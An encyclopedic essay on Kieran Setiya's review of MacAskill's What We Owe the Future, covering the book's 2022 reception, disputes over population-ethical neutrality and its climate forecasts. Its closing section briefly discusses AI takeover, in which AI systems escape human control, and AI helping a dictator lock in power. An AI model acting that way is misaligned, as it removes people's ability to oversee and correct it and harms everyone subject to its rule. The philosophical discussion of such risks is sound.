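# Kieran Setiya's Review of What We Owe the Future and the Book's Reception in 2022

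## The book, its launch and its reviewers

*What We Owe the Future* is a work of philosophy for general readers by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford. Basic Books published it in the United States on 16 August 2022. MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Newspapers, magazines and philosophers reviewed the book within weeks. Much of its argument assumes that adding happy people to the world makes it better. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, one of the book's earliest critics, disputed this assumption.

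MacAskill was 35 when the book came out and known as a co-founder of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. According to *Want to Do More Good?* (Bajekal, 2022), he and the philosopher Toby Ord started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to pledge a tenth of their income. The careers charity 80,000 Hours followed in 2011 and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. By the summer of 2022, more than 7,000 people had signed the pledge, and foundations close to the movement had given away over $600 million in the previous year, about four times as much as five years earlier. MacAskill lived on £26,000 a year and donated the proceeds of the book. The movement had become known for cheap, well-tested ways of helping the global poor, but many of its leaders had since turned to dangers facing future generations.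 The book is MacAskill's public case for that change.

### The argument in outline

MacAskill opens the book by asking readers to imagine living every human life in turn, from the first person to the last. As Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) retells it, someone who had reached 2022 would have lived for about four trillion years. If humanity lasts as long as an average mammalian species, 99.5 percent of the experience would still lie ahead.

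MacAskill's case rests on three premises: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives better. He does not think these "particularly controversial", but says that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". Baggini similarly observed in *Save the Children's Children* that the premises look "boringly obvious" but their implications do not.

MacAskill supports the first premise with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a barefoot child will cut herself on the shards, the hiker ought to pick them up, and it seems to make no difference whether the child comes by tomorrow or in a thousand years. The second premise rests on population estimates. Setiya (2022), in *The New Moral Mathematics*, gives a cautious estimate that if humanity survives another million years at a tenth of its present population, some 8 trillion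 people are still to come, a thousand for each person now alive. MacAskill's own figure is about 50 quadrillion, which assumes that the population stays at its present size for 500 million years.

The argument's practical importance depends on the third premise, because large numbers matter only if somebody can affect them. Longtermists usually reason here with expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In Setiya's example, 8 trillion lives are at stake, so cutting the risk of early extinction by one in a million is worth 8 million lives in expectation, which on this reckoning is better than saving a million people today for certain. Many readers distrust any argument in which an enormous benefit makes up for a tiny chance. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, thought MacAskill could answer them,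 since MacAskill has in mind a chance of affecting the far future that is more like one percent. Several reviewers doubted that anyone can know such a figure.

Longtermism as MacAskill defines it leaves room for other duties. Strong longtermism is the more demanding view that the long-term future is the most important moral priority. The book defends the weaker view, but reviewers did not always keep the two apart. The reviewer for City Journal, the magazine of the free-market think tank the Manhattan Institute, defined longtermism as the thesis that we ought to maximise the total good in the world's future, a much stronger claim than the book's definition. The confusion is partly due to the arithmetic, because once 50 quadrillion people are counted, it is hard to see what would stop them from outweighing everything else.

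MacAskill describes two ways to improve the future. One is to ensure that civilisation survives, which would lengthen the line on a graph of human well-being over time. The other is to change civilisation's trajectory, which would raise the line. He compares possible changes by asking how much good each would do, how long the effect would last, and whether the change would have happened anyway.

The topic of survival includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. MacAskill thinks it would be hard to kill everyone. Even after a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people, he expects the survivors to rebuild, partly because they would still have the seeds of modern crops and would know that farming works. His main worry about recovery is a shortage of easily reached coal. The first industrial revolution ran on deposits near the surface,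 and people have burnt most of those, which gives him a second reason, besides the climate, for leaving the rest in the ground. He also fears a long technological stagnation, in which humanity would spend centuries able to destroy itself but without the means of defence.

MacAskill's chief example of a change in trajectory is the abolition of slavery. Britain gave up the slave trade while it was highly profitable. Abolition raised the price of sugar by about half, compensation to slave owners came to 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending, and enforcement took almost 2 percent of national income a year from 1807 to 1867. A country following its economic interest would hardly have done this, so MacAskill tentatively credits the campaigners, beginning with a handful of Quakers, and concludes that abolition was not inevitable. Alexander agreed that the campaigners clearly brought the end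 of slavery forward, but he argued that slavery might have ended even if they had failed, because others might have taken up the cause.

The example matters because MacAskill thinks the chance to change values may not last. He compares the present to molten glass, which can still take many shapes before it sets. Value lock-in is an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. In the book, it would come chiefly through advanced AI, for instance if a dictator used AI to build a surveillance state that nobody could overthrow. AI takeover is a separate danger, in which humanity loses control over its future to AI systems that do not do what people want. MacAskill discusses it apart from extinction because the AI systems would carry on after us. Given so much uncertainty, he recommends taking actions that look good across many possible futures, keeping options open,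 and learning more.

### The launch

The publicity started before the book was on sale. Organisers in the movement asked supporters in March to pre-order copies, and the economist Tyler Cowen recorded a podcast with MacAskill on 7 July, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), in which Cowen called the book "excellent". MacAskill's list of his *Writing* dates his essay "The Case for Longtermism" in the New York Times to 5 August and an explainer for the BBC to 7 August. Gideon Lewis-Kraus's profile for the New Yorker, *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (2022), went online on 8 August. Ezra Klein's podcast interview followed on 9 August and Bajekal's cover story for Time on 10 August. An essay in Foreign Affairs came out later that week. A conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris followed on 14 August, and a nearly three-hour episode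 of the 80,000 Hours podcast on 15 August. The Atlantic ran another of MacAskill's essays on publication day. The British edition, subtitled *A Million-Year View*, was dated 1 September. Crary (2023), a philosopher critical of the movement, remembered "a blitz of largely positive media attention" that extended to The Daily Show.

Much of this was either MacAskill's own words or his conversations with people who already liked the idea. He had co-founded the organisation behind the 80,000 Hours podcast, and Bajekal disclosed that she had signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2014 and gave away about 15 percent of her income. Lewis-Kraus was more detached. The summary under his headline included the question of whether MacAskill's followers, now fretting about "runaway A.I.", had seen the threats clearly or "lost their way".

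The book sold well for a work of philosophy, though its sales were small compared with the coverage it received. It ranked seventh in the *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2022) of 4 September, which covered sales for the week ending 20 August, and twelfth in the list of 18 September. The newspaper marked the first entry with a dagger to show that some retailers had reported bulk orders. One of the book's promoters said these orders had gone to events and university reading groups and made up a minority of sales.

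Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022), which uses BookScan sales figures, is harder to reconcile with the first chart. The book was missing from its top 25 for the launch week, then ranked eighteenth a week later, with 2,597 copies sold that week and 14,013 in the year so far. More than 11,000 copies had therefore sold earlier, while the second-placed title of the launch week had sold 8,950, so weak sales can hardly explain the book's absence. By comparison, Jared Kushner's White House memoir sold 46,368 copies in its first week on the same chart. Far more Americans must have encountered longtermism in a magazine or a podcast than in the hardback.

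### The reviews

Oliver Burkeman wrote the warmest review in a major newspaper, published in the Guardian on 25 August. Burkeman, who writes about how to live with limited time, called it the most inspiring book on "ethical living" he had ever read, and "unapologetically optimistic and bracingly realistic". MacAskill won him over by taking the end of civilisation seriously while still leaving the reader wanting to do something. Bajekal reacted similarly. She was unsure how anyone could steer the far future, but MacAskill's picture of how good life might become moved her, and she decided that "it seems worth trying".

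Prospect's reviewer, writing on 6 October, engaged more closely with the reasoning. The reviewer liked the image of molten glass and an argument that people today can communicate with almost everyone, whereas a Roman could not easily send ideas to Han China and descendants scattered among the galaxies will lose that ability again. The review then considers two objections. The first is that we are best at helping those near to us, because we know what they need. The reply is that most people accept some duty to strangers abroad, and strangers in the future seem no different. The second is that later generations will be richer and cleverer and can solve their own problems more cheaply. The reviewer wanted more from MacAskill on this objection, to which the reply is that nobody can predict which technologies will arrive, so it would be foolish to gamble on them.

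Prospect's reviewer ends by asking why we should risk it, and holds that we may not put our convenience first if there is "even the remotest chance" of destroying our descendants. Taken literally, that would forbid nearly everything, since almost every action carries some chance of distant harm. An expected-value calculation at least weighs the size of the chance against the burden of avoiding it. The favourable reviewers also spent little effort on the claim that Setiya attacked. Prospect's reviewer admired the pages on population ethics (the study of how to judge choices that affect who will exist and how many) for the point that trivial acts change which people are born, not for any argument that more happy people make a better world.

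The publisher made the reception look warmer than it was. Kirkus Reviews, a book-trade magazine, had recommended the book in May but called a future of millions of years "perhaps touchingly optimistic", given how long mammalian species tend to last. Hachette Book Group's page for *What We Owe the Future* shortens this to "Touchingly optimistic…" and presents it as praise. The same page quotes Setiya calling the book "instructive" and "intelligent", but omits his objections.

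Setiya was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to MIT News' *Facing reality, however painful it may be*, he published his own book of moral philosophy for general readers, *Life Is Hard*, in the same year. His review in Boston Review is dated 15 August, the day before *What We Owe the Future* was published.

Other critics were harsher. Émile P. Torres, in Salon on 20 August, asked whose future MacAskill had in mind, and whether it included Indigenous peoples, Muslims and the Global South. Barton Swaim, in the Wall Street Journal on 26 August, found the book full of "highfalutin truisms" and thought MacAskill owed readers an apology. Christine Emba in the Washington Post, Regina Rini in the Times Literary Supplement and Kathleen Stock in UnHerd objected in different ways to the book's distance from actual people. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, in The New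 Republic, criticized the cost of the growth and technology that MacAskill's good future would require.

| Reviewer | Outlet | Date | Verdict | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | Kirkus Reviews | 17 May 2022 | Favourable | Perhaps too hopeful about how long humanity will last |
| Setiya | Boston Review | 15 August 2022 | Critical, with praise | The conclusions need a doubtful claim about the value of creating people |
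| Torres | Salon | 20 August 2022 | Hostile | Neglects most of the world's peoples |
| Burkeman | The Guardian | 25 August 2022 | Very favourable | None of weight |
| Swaim | Wall Street Journal | 26 August 2022 | Hostile | Truisms, and false confidence about a million years |
| Emba | Washington Post | 2022 | Critical | Future people cannot complain, which makes them convenient to serve |
| Rini | Times Literary Supplement | 2022 | Critical | "More clever than wise" |
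| Stock | UnHerd | 2022 | Critical | Bloodless, nerdish calculation |
| Alexander | Astral Codex Ten | 2022 | Mixed | Arguments about potential people resemble a mugging by logic |
| Unsigned | Prospect | 6 October 2022 | Favourable | Too little on whether later generations can solve their own problems |

Every review with an exact date in the table came out before 11 November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. FTX's founder was one of effective altruism's two largest donors. *Book Tour*, Christman's (2022) review in the magazine Plough, came out on 1 December, and Crary's essay dates from April 2023, so neither is evidence of what people thought of longtermism before the collapse.

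City Journal's reviewer, a self-described "35-year-old campus-dweller", surveyed the other reviews as well as the book. The reviewer quotes the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal but does not mention FTX, so the review probably dates from autumn 2022, before FTX collapsed. The reviewer mostly sides with MacAskill but has a serious reservation about his treating moral progress like scientific progress. A visitor from the future could show us that their machines work, the reviewer argues, but would struggle to show us that their values are better than ours.

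City Journal's reviewer saw two divides underlying the disagreements about the book. The first is philosophical: some people think morality depends on humanity, while others think moral facts are part of the universe, as atoms are, and would hold even if there were no humans. The second is cultural, and is over whether philosophy is more like mathematics and science or more like literature. Rini, who called the book "actuarial science fiction", and Stock, who mocked its "logic-chopping", are on the literary side. The reviewer replied to them that societies already weigh lives against costs, as they did in the pandemic, and that we can use arithmetic to work out what to do once we have settled what to value.

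The cultural divide explains much of the reviews' tone. The philosophical divide fits Setiya only in part. He writes that morality is "made for us" and rests on a common humanity that AI cannot share, which puts him on the human side. But his main objection doesn't depend on that view. Someone who believed that moral facts are as independent of us as atoms could still deny that adding a happy person always makes the world better.

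## Setiya's argument about adding people to the world

Setiya's argument starts from the calculation about extinction, in which cutting the risk by one in a million is worth 8 million lives in expectation and so is better than saving a million people today. Setiya also drew a harsher conclusion about utilitarianism, the theory that we must always maximise expected total well-being. A utilitarian would have to approve of killing a million people if it cut the risk by the same amount and had no other bad effects. Effective altruists can refuse, because they can respect people's rights and use such calculations only for charity, but even there the calculation seems to favour the future.

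Nearly all of the 8 million are people who would never be born if humanity died out. Cutting the risk by one in a million also protects the 8 billion people now alive, but it saves only 8,000 of them in expectation. If only those people counted, saving a million people today would be 125 times better than cutting the risk, whereas cutting the risk is 8 times better if the unborn count equally. The calculation therefore favors cutting the risk only if a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death.

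In *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022), Katie Steele quotes the passage in which Setiya compares three outcomes: world peace, the death of 99 percent of people, and human extinction. Most people agree that peace is the best and extinction the worst, but they disagree about how much worse each outcome is than the one before. With 8 billion people alive, the 99 percent disaster would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill the remaining 80 million as well. Judged by deaths, the larger difference is between peace and the disaster, but longtermists think it is between the disaster and extinction. Their reason is that survivors of a disaster may rebuild, while extinction also rules out everyone who would have been born later. Setiya cautiously estimates the number of those future people at 8 trillion, which is 100,000 times the 80 million survivors.

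Setiya concluded that if adding good lives is neutral, then "the extra lives don't make the world a better place, all by themselves", and small risks of extinction no longer outweigh every other concern. He allowed that we may be doing far too little about pandemics, nuclear war and value lock-in, but he thought we should care about how well people's lives go rather than how many good lives there will be.

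### The total view and neutrality

MacAskill writes that population ethics "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation" (quoted in Eric Schliesser (2023), *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*). He favours the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if the sum of well-being in it is greater. His argument for it is that good lives are good and "more of a good thing is better", a line quoted in the critical review *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*. He does not think anyone has a duty to have children, though he does see a moral case for settling space. Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, notes that because MacAskill is uncertain about the total view, he sets a low threshold of well-being that a life must pass before it improves the world. The threshold is so low that it changes little in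 practice.

The total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Another has 2 trillion people, each with a well-being of 1 and a life barely worth living. The second world's total is 2 trillion, so on the total view it is better.

Peter Wolfendale explains in *The Weight of Forever* that other ways of counting have ugly results too. If we go by average well-being, we could improve a wretched world by adding miserable people, as long as they were slightly less miserable than everyone else. If lives count in favour of a world only above some high threshold, adding a few people in misery can be better than adding many whose lives fall just below that threshold.

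One way out is the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life does not in itself make the world better or worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up in 1973 by saying that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Defenders of neutrality usually add that creating a miserable person does make the world worse.

### The mother with a vitamin deficiency

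In the Twitter thread *practical reasoning*, Wolfendale (2022) retells a story that MacAskill uses to argue against neutrality. A couple are thinking of having a child, but the mother has a vitamin deficiency. If they conceive now, the child will suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements first, they will have a child without migraines. They could also have no child. According to MacAskill, neutrality implies that having either child is as good as having none, so having one would be as good as having the other. But the couple obviously ought to wait, he argues, so neutrality must be false.

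Setiya replied that having a child with a good enough life is on a par with having none. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, neither is better, and they are not exactly equal, so a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. He compared this to choosing a career. A well-paid philosophy job is better than a badly paid one, but both can be on a par with being a poet. Similarly, having a child without migraines can be better than having one with them, while both are on a par with having no child.

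This answer works, and Andreas Mogensen (2023) reached the same view of neutrality in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, a paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He imagined one person with a well-being of 5, to whom we might add a second person at either 5 or 6. If "neutral" meant "exactly as good", adding the person at 5 would be exactly as good as adding the person at 6, which is very hard to believe. Mogensen therefore read neutrality as the claim that the larger population is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the smaller one. That relation is not transitive, because it can hold between A and B and between B and C without holding between A and C. Parity is supposed to lack transitivity, so this is no objection to Setiya, and "better than" is still transitive. John Broome discussed neutrality in these terms in 2005,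 so the vitamin story refutes a version of neutrality that its defenders had long ago given up.

Wolfendale went further. He called the story "an exceptionally good example of how decision theory can rot one's brain", because it turns every moral question into a ranking of outcomes. He thought it was enough to have a conditional obligation, under which you may have a child or not, but if you have one, you should conceive it so as to avoid the migraines. The philosopher Johann Frick had worked out such a view in detail in 2020. In his review of the book, Wolfendale concluded that MacAskill's consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, cannot express neutrality.

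That is too strong, since parity expresses neutrality as a relation between outcomes. Conditional obligations also apply only when people have a choice, so they don't settle whether it would be bad if an unstoppable asteroid ended humanity. On a later version of Frick's view, the ranking of outcomes depends on which options are available. Mogensen made a similar point against that version, since outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them.

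MacAskill has another argument against neutrality, and Wolfendale's reply to it is more useful. Tiny changes in the circumstances of conception change who is born, so a large climate policy would eventually produce a different set of people. The policy could not make the future better for any of them, because without it they would not have existed. If only benefits to particular people mattered, no long-term policy would be better than any other. Wolfendale answered that we can have obligations to whoever comes after us. A school has duties to next year's pupils before anyone knows who they will be. Philosophers call such an obligation *de dicto* because it attaches to a description, whereas a *de re* obligation is to a particular person. Setiya's concern for "those who will exist" makes good sense when read *de dicto*.

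### What neutrality costs

Setiya's answer to the vitamin story removes an objection to neutrality, but neutrality still has implications that are hard to accept. If good lives add no value, a future utopia is no better than a barren rock with nobody on it. Neutrality also only partly avoids the repugnant conclusion. It implies that a huge population living dreary lives is on a par with a smaller one living very well, so neither is better. Most people would rank the utopia above the rock and the smaller population above the huge one. The total view supports only the first of these rankings, and neutrality supports neither.

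A compromise would treat adding lives as neutral only up to a certain level of well-being and count lives above that level as improvements. Utopia would then rank above the rock again. But this would not help Setiya much, because the trillions of people in a flourishing future might well live above that level, and longtermists could then count the value of their lives again.

Nobody thinks that twenty more happy years are neutral for the person who would live them, since early death would then be harmless. If extra happy years are good, it seems odd that extra happy lives are not. A defender of neutrality can reply that someone who dies young loses those years, while someone who is never born loses nothing. The same reply helps answer the thought that we should be glad Cleopatra's generation did not choose to be the last. We can be glad because we exist, but if they had stopped having children,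 their descendants would not have existed to be disappointed.

The barren rock is also less troubling in practice than it first appears. People alive now want children, and much of what they build would seem pointless if humanity were about to end. Neutrality is compatible with these reasons for continuing, and with the objection to killing people, which is how most extinctions would happen. The hard case is a last generation perfectly content to have no successors. A longtermist thinks they would be making a terrible mistake, but a defender of neutrality may not. Examples are unlikely to settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether something can be good without being good for anyone who exists independently of the choice.

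One could also refuse to rank whole worlds by their well-being. Many paradoxes in population ethics depend on the assumption that such a ranking exists, and people can judge particular situations sensibly without one. But refusing to rank worlds is closer to giving up on a general theory than to offering a better one. It also would not suit Setiya, because his conclusion is about what makes the world a better place.

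### Greedy neutrality

Steele raised a more technical and more damaging objection. Broome had called neutrality "greedy" because neutral additions can cancel out unrelated good and bad changes. Steele illustrated this with an example by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the numbers stand for lifetime well-being.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
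| D | 3 | 4 | Never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | Never exists |

D and E differ only by the addition of a person with a good life, so under neutrality neither is better. The same goes for G and F. E and F contain the same three people, but F has a higher total, 9 against 8, and it is shared equally, so F is plausibly better than E.

In the move from D to F, the second person loses a unit of well-being and a third person comes into existence. A loss plus a neutral change should be bad overall. But F is better than E, so if D were better than F, it would also be better than E. Neutrality rules that out, so F is not worse than D, which means that adding the third person has offset the second person's loss.

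Gains can disappear in the same way. In the move from G to E, the second person gains a unit and a third person comes into existence with a good life, so E ought to be better than G. But if it were, F would be better than G too, and neutrality rules that out as well.

Steele then applied the point to Setiya's three outcomes. Neutrality does shrink the gap between the 99 percent disaster and extinction, as Setiya wanted. But it also threatens the ranking of world peace above extinction, even though peace is a huge gain for everyone alive and brings trillions of excellent lives. In a hypothetical world, everyone now alive dies, as in extinction, but the future people somehow still come into existence and live even better lives than they would after world peace. The gains to trillions of people might make this world better than peace. If it is, peace cannot be better than extinction, because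 this world differs from extinction only by the addition of good lives and so, under neutrality, is not better than extinction itself.

Setiya could resist the last step, which assumes that gains to trillions of people can make up for the deaths of 8 billion. Steele says that she adds up well-being within a fixed population for simplicity, and someone who refused to offset deaths with gains to others could still rank peace above extinction. The smaller example is harder to answer, because the claim that F is better than E requires only a modest preference for more well-being, equally shared. Setiya can therefore limit how greedy neutrality is, but he probably cannot eliminate its greediness.

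Greediness sometimes helps the defender of neutrality. Some philosophers have argued that if happy lives count for nothing and miserable lives count against the world, extinction must be desirable, since any future will contain some misery. Mogensen replied that the argument fails because neutral lives can cancel bad things, including the badness of some miserable lives. A similar point answers the charge that neutrality would let us trade the whole future for one good party. Suppose a living person would have a well-being of 6 if the world ended after a party, and 5 if it continued and one more person was born, also at 5. The party is not better than continuing, as we can see by comparing both with a lopsided world where the living person has 6 and the extra person has 1. Continuing is better than the lopsided world, so if the party were better than continuing, it would also be better than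 the lopsided world, which under neutrality it isn't. But neutrality doesn't imply that the party is worse than continuing either, and many people will find that too weak.

Rabinowicz, Frick and the philosopher Jacob Nebel have accepted that a bad change plus a neutral one need not be bad overall. This position is consistent, but it makes it hard to say why survival is better than extinction. In a talk for Long Now Boston in December 2022, Setiya proposed that we care about "the continuation of the human story" rather than the number of lives. He said we have unfinished business, including injustice, ignorance and our "inhibited capacity for love". That would give us a reason to prevent extinction without counting the unborn. But Mogensen's analysis suggests that if neutral lives can cancel good things, they might also cancel the value of continuing the story.

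Steele concluded that critics should question whether longtermist principles apply to our actual choices, which depends on what we can predict and affect. Hayden Wilkinson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *How to neglect the long term*. He proved a series of impossibility results for views that reject longtermism whatever the facts turn out to be, and he suspected that rejecting it in this way has greater theoretical drawbacks than accepting it.

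The debate has since moved into academic publishing, with chapters by both Steele and Mogensen in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, an essay responding to the volume, criticizes it for ignoring the work of Ruth Chang, who developed the idea of parity, and criticizes Steele for assuming that all futures fit on a single scale. The second criticism does not fit Steele's 2022 talk, in which neutrality means that some outcomes have no common ranking.

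### Other philosophers on the book

Plant shared Setiya's doubt but directed it at the book's first premise, that future people count. MacAskill compares people distant in time with people distant in space. Plant objected that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while most people of the far future are hypothetical. He asked whether we could harm James Bond. He thought MacAskill needed the premise "hypothetical people count", which more readers would have questioned. He also thought MacAskill had made the total view sound more settled than it is. MacAskill mentions that he and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory, but Plant remarked that nobody would need to announce this if it were uncontroversial.

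The complaint about presentation is fair, but Plant overstated the consequences when he wrote that neutrality would be "a severe challenge to longtermism", because it would severely challenge only one part of it. MacAskill accepts that neutrality would weaken the case for preventing extinction, but thinks the case for improving whatever future we have would survive. Hilary Greaves, his co-author on strong longtermism, made the same point in 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, saying that we may be able to raise average well-being for a very long time without changing how many people live. Preventing a lasting tyranny would be an example. Setiya's mention of value lock-in suggests that he would not object.

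Plant's other main objection applies even to this reduced longtermism. He argued that the book's three premises do not show that the future is a *key* priority. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody would infer that helping them is a key moral priority. To show that the future is one, MacAskill would need to compare it with rival causes such as global poverty, and Plant found no such comparison in the book.

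Wolfendale's most original criticism was of the idea that we should make the best world we can, as an artisan perfects an ornament. If well-being is all that matters, we might do best to design one ideal bearer of it and fill the universe with copies. Wolfendale thought such a universe would lack the diversity and novelty that make a world beautiful. He compared lives to works of art, which often have no single ranking. A Matisse painting, for example, may be neither better nor worse than a Mallarmé poem. This resembles Setiya's idea of parity, but Wolfendale doubts that the goodness of lives can be judged by one measure, whereas Setiya doubts that more good lives make a better world.

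Regina Rini, writing in the Times Literary Supplement, objected to the forecasting. Wolfendale quotes her comparison of longtermists with "Pleistocene chieftains setting aside sharpened flint for twenty-first-century spearheads". The chieftains could have been right about the value of our lives and still had no idea what we needed. If Rini is right, the longtermist's calculation fails even if every added life makes the world better, because we cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes or even list them.

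## Disputes over the book's forecasts for climate and AI

Rini's doubt about forecasting applied to the whole book. Other reviewers focused on its predictions about climate change and AI, and thought MacAskill was too calm about both. Most of the criticism on climate came from opponents of longtermism, while the criticism on AI came from people who shared his outlook.

### Seven degrees, and fifteen

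In the book's worst climate case, people burn all the fossil fuel they can recover. According to Alexander Zaitchik's review in The New Republic, MacAskill puts this at 300 years' worth of fuel and three trillion tons of carbon, enough to warm the world by 7 to 9.5 degrees Celsius. MacAskill admits that nobody knows what that world would be like, because most research covers less than five degrees. In a passage that Schliesser quotes in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill expects enormous harm to poor tropical countries and calls this a "colossal injustice", since they have done least to cause the warming. But he finds it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". He reasons that rich countries could adapt, temperate farmland would suffer less, and frozen land further north would thaw. His best guess is that farming would survive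 even fifteen degrees of warming, because the heat "would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions".

Much of the research behind these claims is in a long report by John Halstead on the book's website, *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023). Halstead thought the worst case very unlikely. Under the policies in force when he wrote, he expected about 2.7 degrees of warming, with a 5 percent chance of four degrees and well under a 1 percent chance of six. If people did burn everything, seven degrees would be most likely, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5, so warming could exceed the book's upper figure. Halstead also modelled the chance that warming would directly cause human extinction, and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000.

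Setiya was most alarmed by "how little [MacAskill] is alarmed". In the passage, which Belshaw quotes in *Population ethics*, he wrote that the world was last six degrees warmer 251 million years ago, during the Permian-Triassic extinction, when deserts reached almost to the Arctic and more than 90 percent of species died out. He also cited *Our Final Warning* (2020) by the environmental journalist Mark Lynas, who predicts that at six degrees the oceans would lose their oxygen and release flammable methane, with a risk of roving firestorms. Setiya could not see how we would survive that, let alone fifteen degrees.

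Part of this objection from climate science is mistaken. About 56 million years ago the world was at least ten degrees warmer than before the industrial age, and no mass extinction followed on land. Halstead argues that hot periods have not caused ecological disaster in the past 145 million years, though earlier ones did. The Permian comparison is also inexact. The first pulse of warming was about six degrees, but temperatures eventually rose to more than 17 degrees above today's, and many of the horrors Lynas describes date from that hotter period. Lynas is not always reliable on crops either. He took a study of the 1930s Dust Bowl by Michael Glotter and Joshua Elliott to mean that four degrees of warming could wipe out harvests across the Great Plains and the Midwest. Glotter and Elliott assumed that the droughts of the 1930s had returned, and they found wheat losses of about 30 percent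 however much warming they added.

These corrections help MacAskill more at six degrees of warming than at fifteen, which is only a little below the Permian peak. Fossils can show that wild plants and animals lived through hot periods after thousands of years of gradual warming, but not that billions of people could grow wheat in a world that had heated up within a few centuries.

The best objection to the claim about crops came from a reader, in a comment below Torres (2022), *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, which attacked the book in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 22 November. The reader argued that MacAskill had used the wrong threshold. According to figures the reader took from MacAskill's own source, crops die at about 45 to 47 degrees but can lose nearly all their yield at about 30 to 34 degrees while they are flowering. If these figures are right, global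 agriculture could collapse even if his sentence about lethal limits is true. A member of the book's team wrote in the same discussion that they had asked 106 experts for feedback, but they were answering a different charge, about whether they had really consulted the people they thanked.

Halstead's report covers yields as well as lethal limits, but mostly for smaller amounts of warming. One study he uses projects that 2.4 degrees of warming by 2050 would cut food production by at most 10 percent compared with a world without climate change, while better technology would raise it by more. He also cites a projection that the area of land suitable for farming will grow by 2100, with gains in China, Russia and North America and losses in the tropics. These projections are good reasons to expect enough food at two or three degrees, but they provide little evidence about seven. Later research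 has also weakened the assumption that rich countries will cope best. Carbon Brief's *Staple crops yields face decline in warming world* describes a study in which breadbaskets such as the United States and Europe have less capacity to adapt than poorer regions, because their farmers have bred and managed crops for high yields rather than resilience.

Zaitchik complained that the book ignores global drought, though MacAskill does predict severe drought in poor farming countries at seven to ten degrees of warming. Zaitchik's argument that mass starvation could lead to war was stronger. MacAskill claims only that warming would not *directly* cause collapse, which does not rule out collapse through war. He answers that most conflict researchers consider climate "a small driver relative to other factors", such as economic growth. But that research is mainly about civil wars during the roughly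 one degree of warming so far, and does not show how nuclear-armed states would behave if harvests failed at seven degrees. Halstead put the risk of an existential catastrophe caused indirectly by climate change at about 1 in 100,000, but conceded that there was almost no literature on many of the things he had to estimate.

Zaitchik's larger argument is that the planet cannot support endless growth. He cited the geologist Simon Michaux, who estimated that replacing fossil fuels would take 940 million tons of nickel, or 400 years of mining at current capacity. The 400-year estimate assumes that mining capacity stays constant. Even if Michaux is right about minerals, it doesn't follow that seven degrees of warming would end civilisation. MacAskill also argues that growth must eventually stop, because there are only so many atoms within reach.

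Part of Setiya's complaint would remain even if every forecast in the book were correct. He objected that MacAskill is just as calm about nuclear war, taking comfort in the thought that society would probably survive the death of 99 percent of people. For a longtermist, most of what is at stake is safe if the survivors can rebuild. Setiya thinks that adding good lives is neutral, so for him the deaths are most of the loss.

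### AI takeover and value lock-in

Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that the book distinguishes AI takeover from extinction, which affects what one should worry about. If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would be left to decide what happened next, unless another intelligent species evolved. After a takeover, AI systems would go on making decisions, perhaps for millions of years, and the future would depend on their goals. MacAskill therefore discusses takeover together with value lock-in, since either could make bad values last.

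MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when rival philosophies competed before Chinese culture became more rigid. Writing let ideas influence people for thousands of years, and he thinks AI could extend that to millions. He puts the chance of human-level AI within fifty years at no less than 10 percent. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that writing also produced an explosion of new ideas, so a powerful technology need not make everyone think alike. He adds that a paper MacAskill relies on describes a scenario in which most of the world's great powers agree to set up one lasting institution, which would require something close to world peace. But a dictator who used AI to conquer his rivals would not need their agreement, and Schliesser himself points out that most of the book's historical examples of lock-in came from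 conquest.

Setiya noted drily that the book gets to "our new AI overlords without ever becoming bleak". He also wrote, in a line City Journal quotes, that morality "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share". If he is right, we can't build a superior intelligence and expect it to discover the moral truth for us, which weakens the case for welcoming AI rulers as wiser than we are. But an AI system could seize power, or help a dictator keep it, without sharing our morality. If anything, Setiya's view makes a takeover more frightening, since the new rulers would have no access to morality at all. It also leaves open whether AI systems could suffer, because a creature can suffer without sharing human morality.

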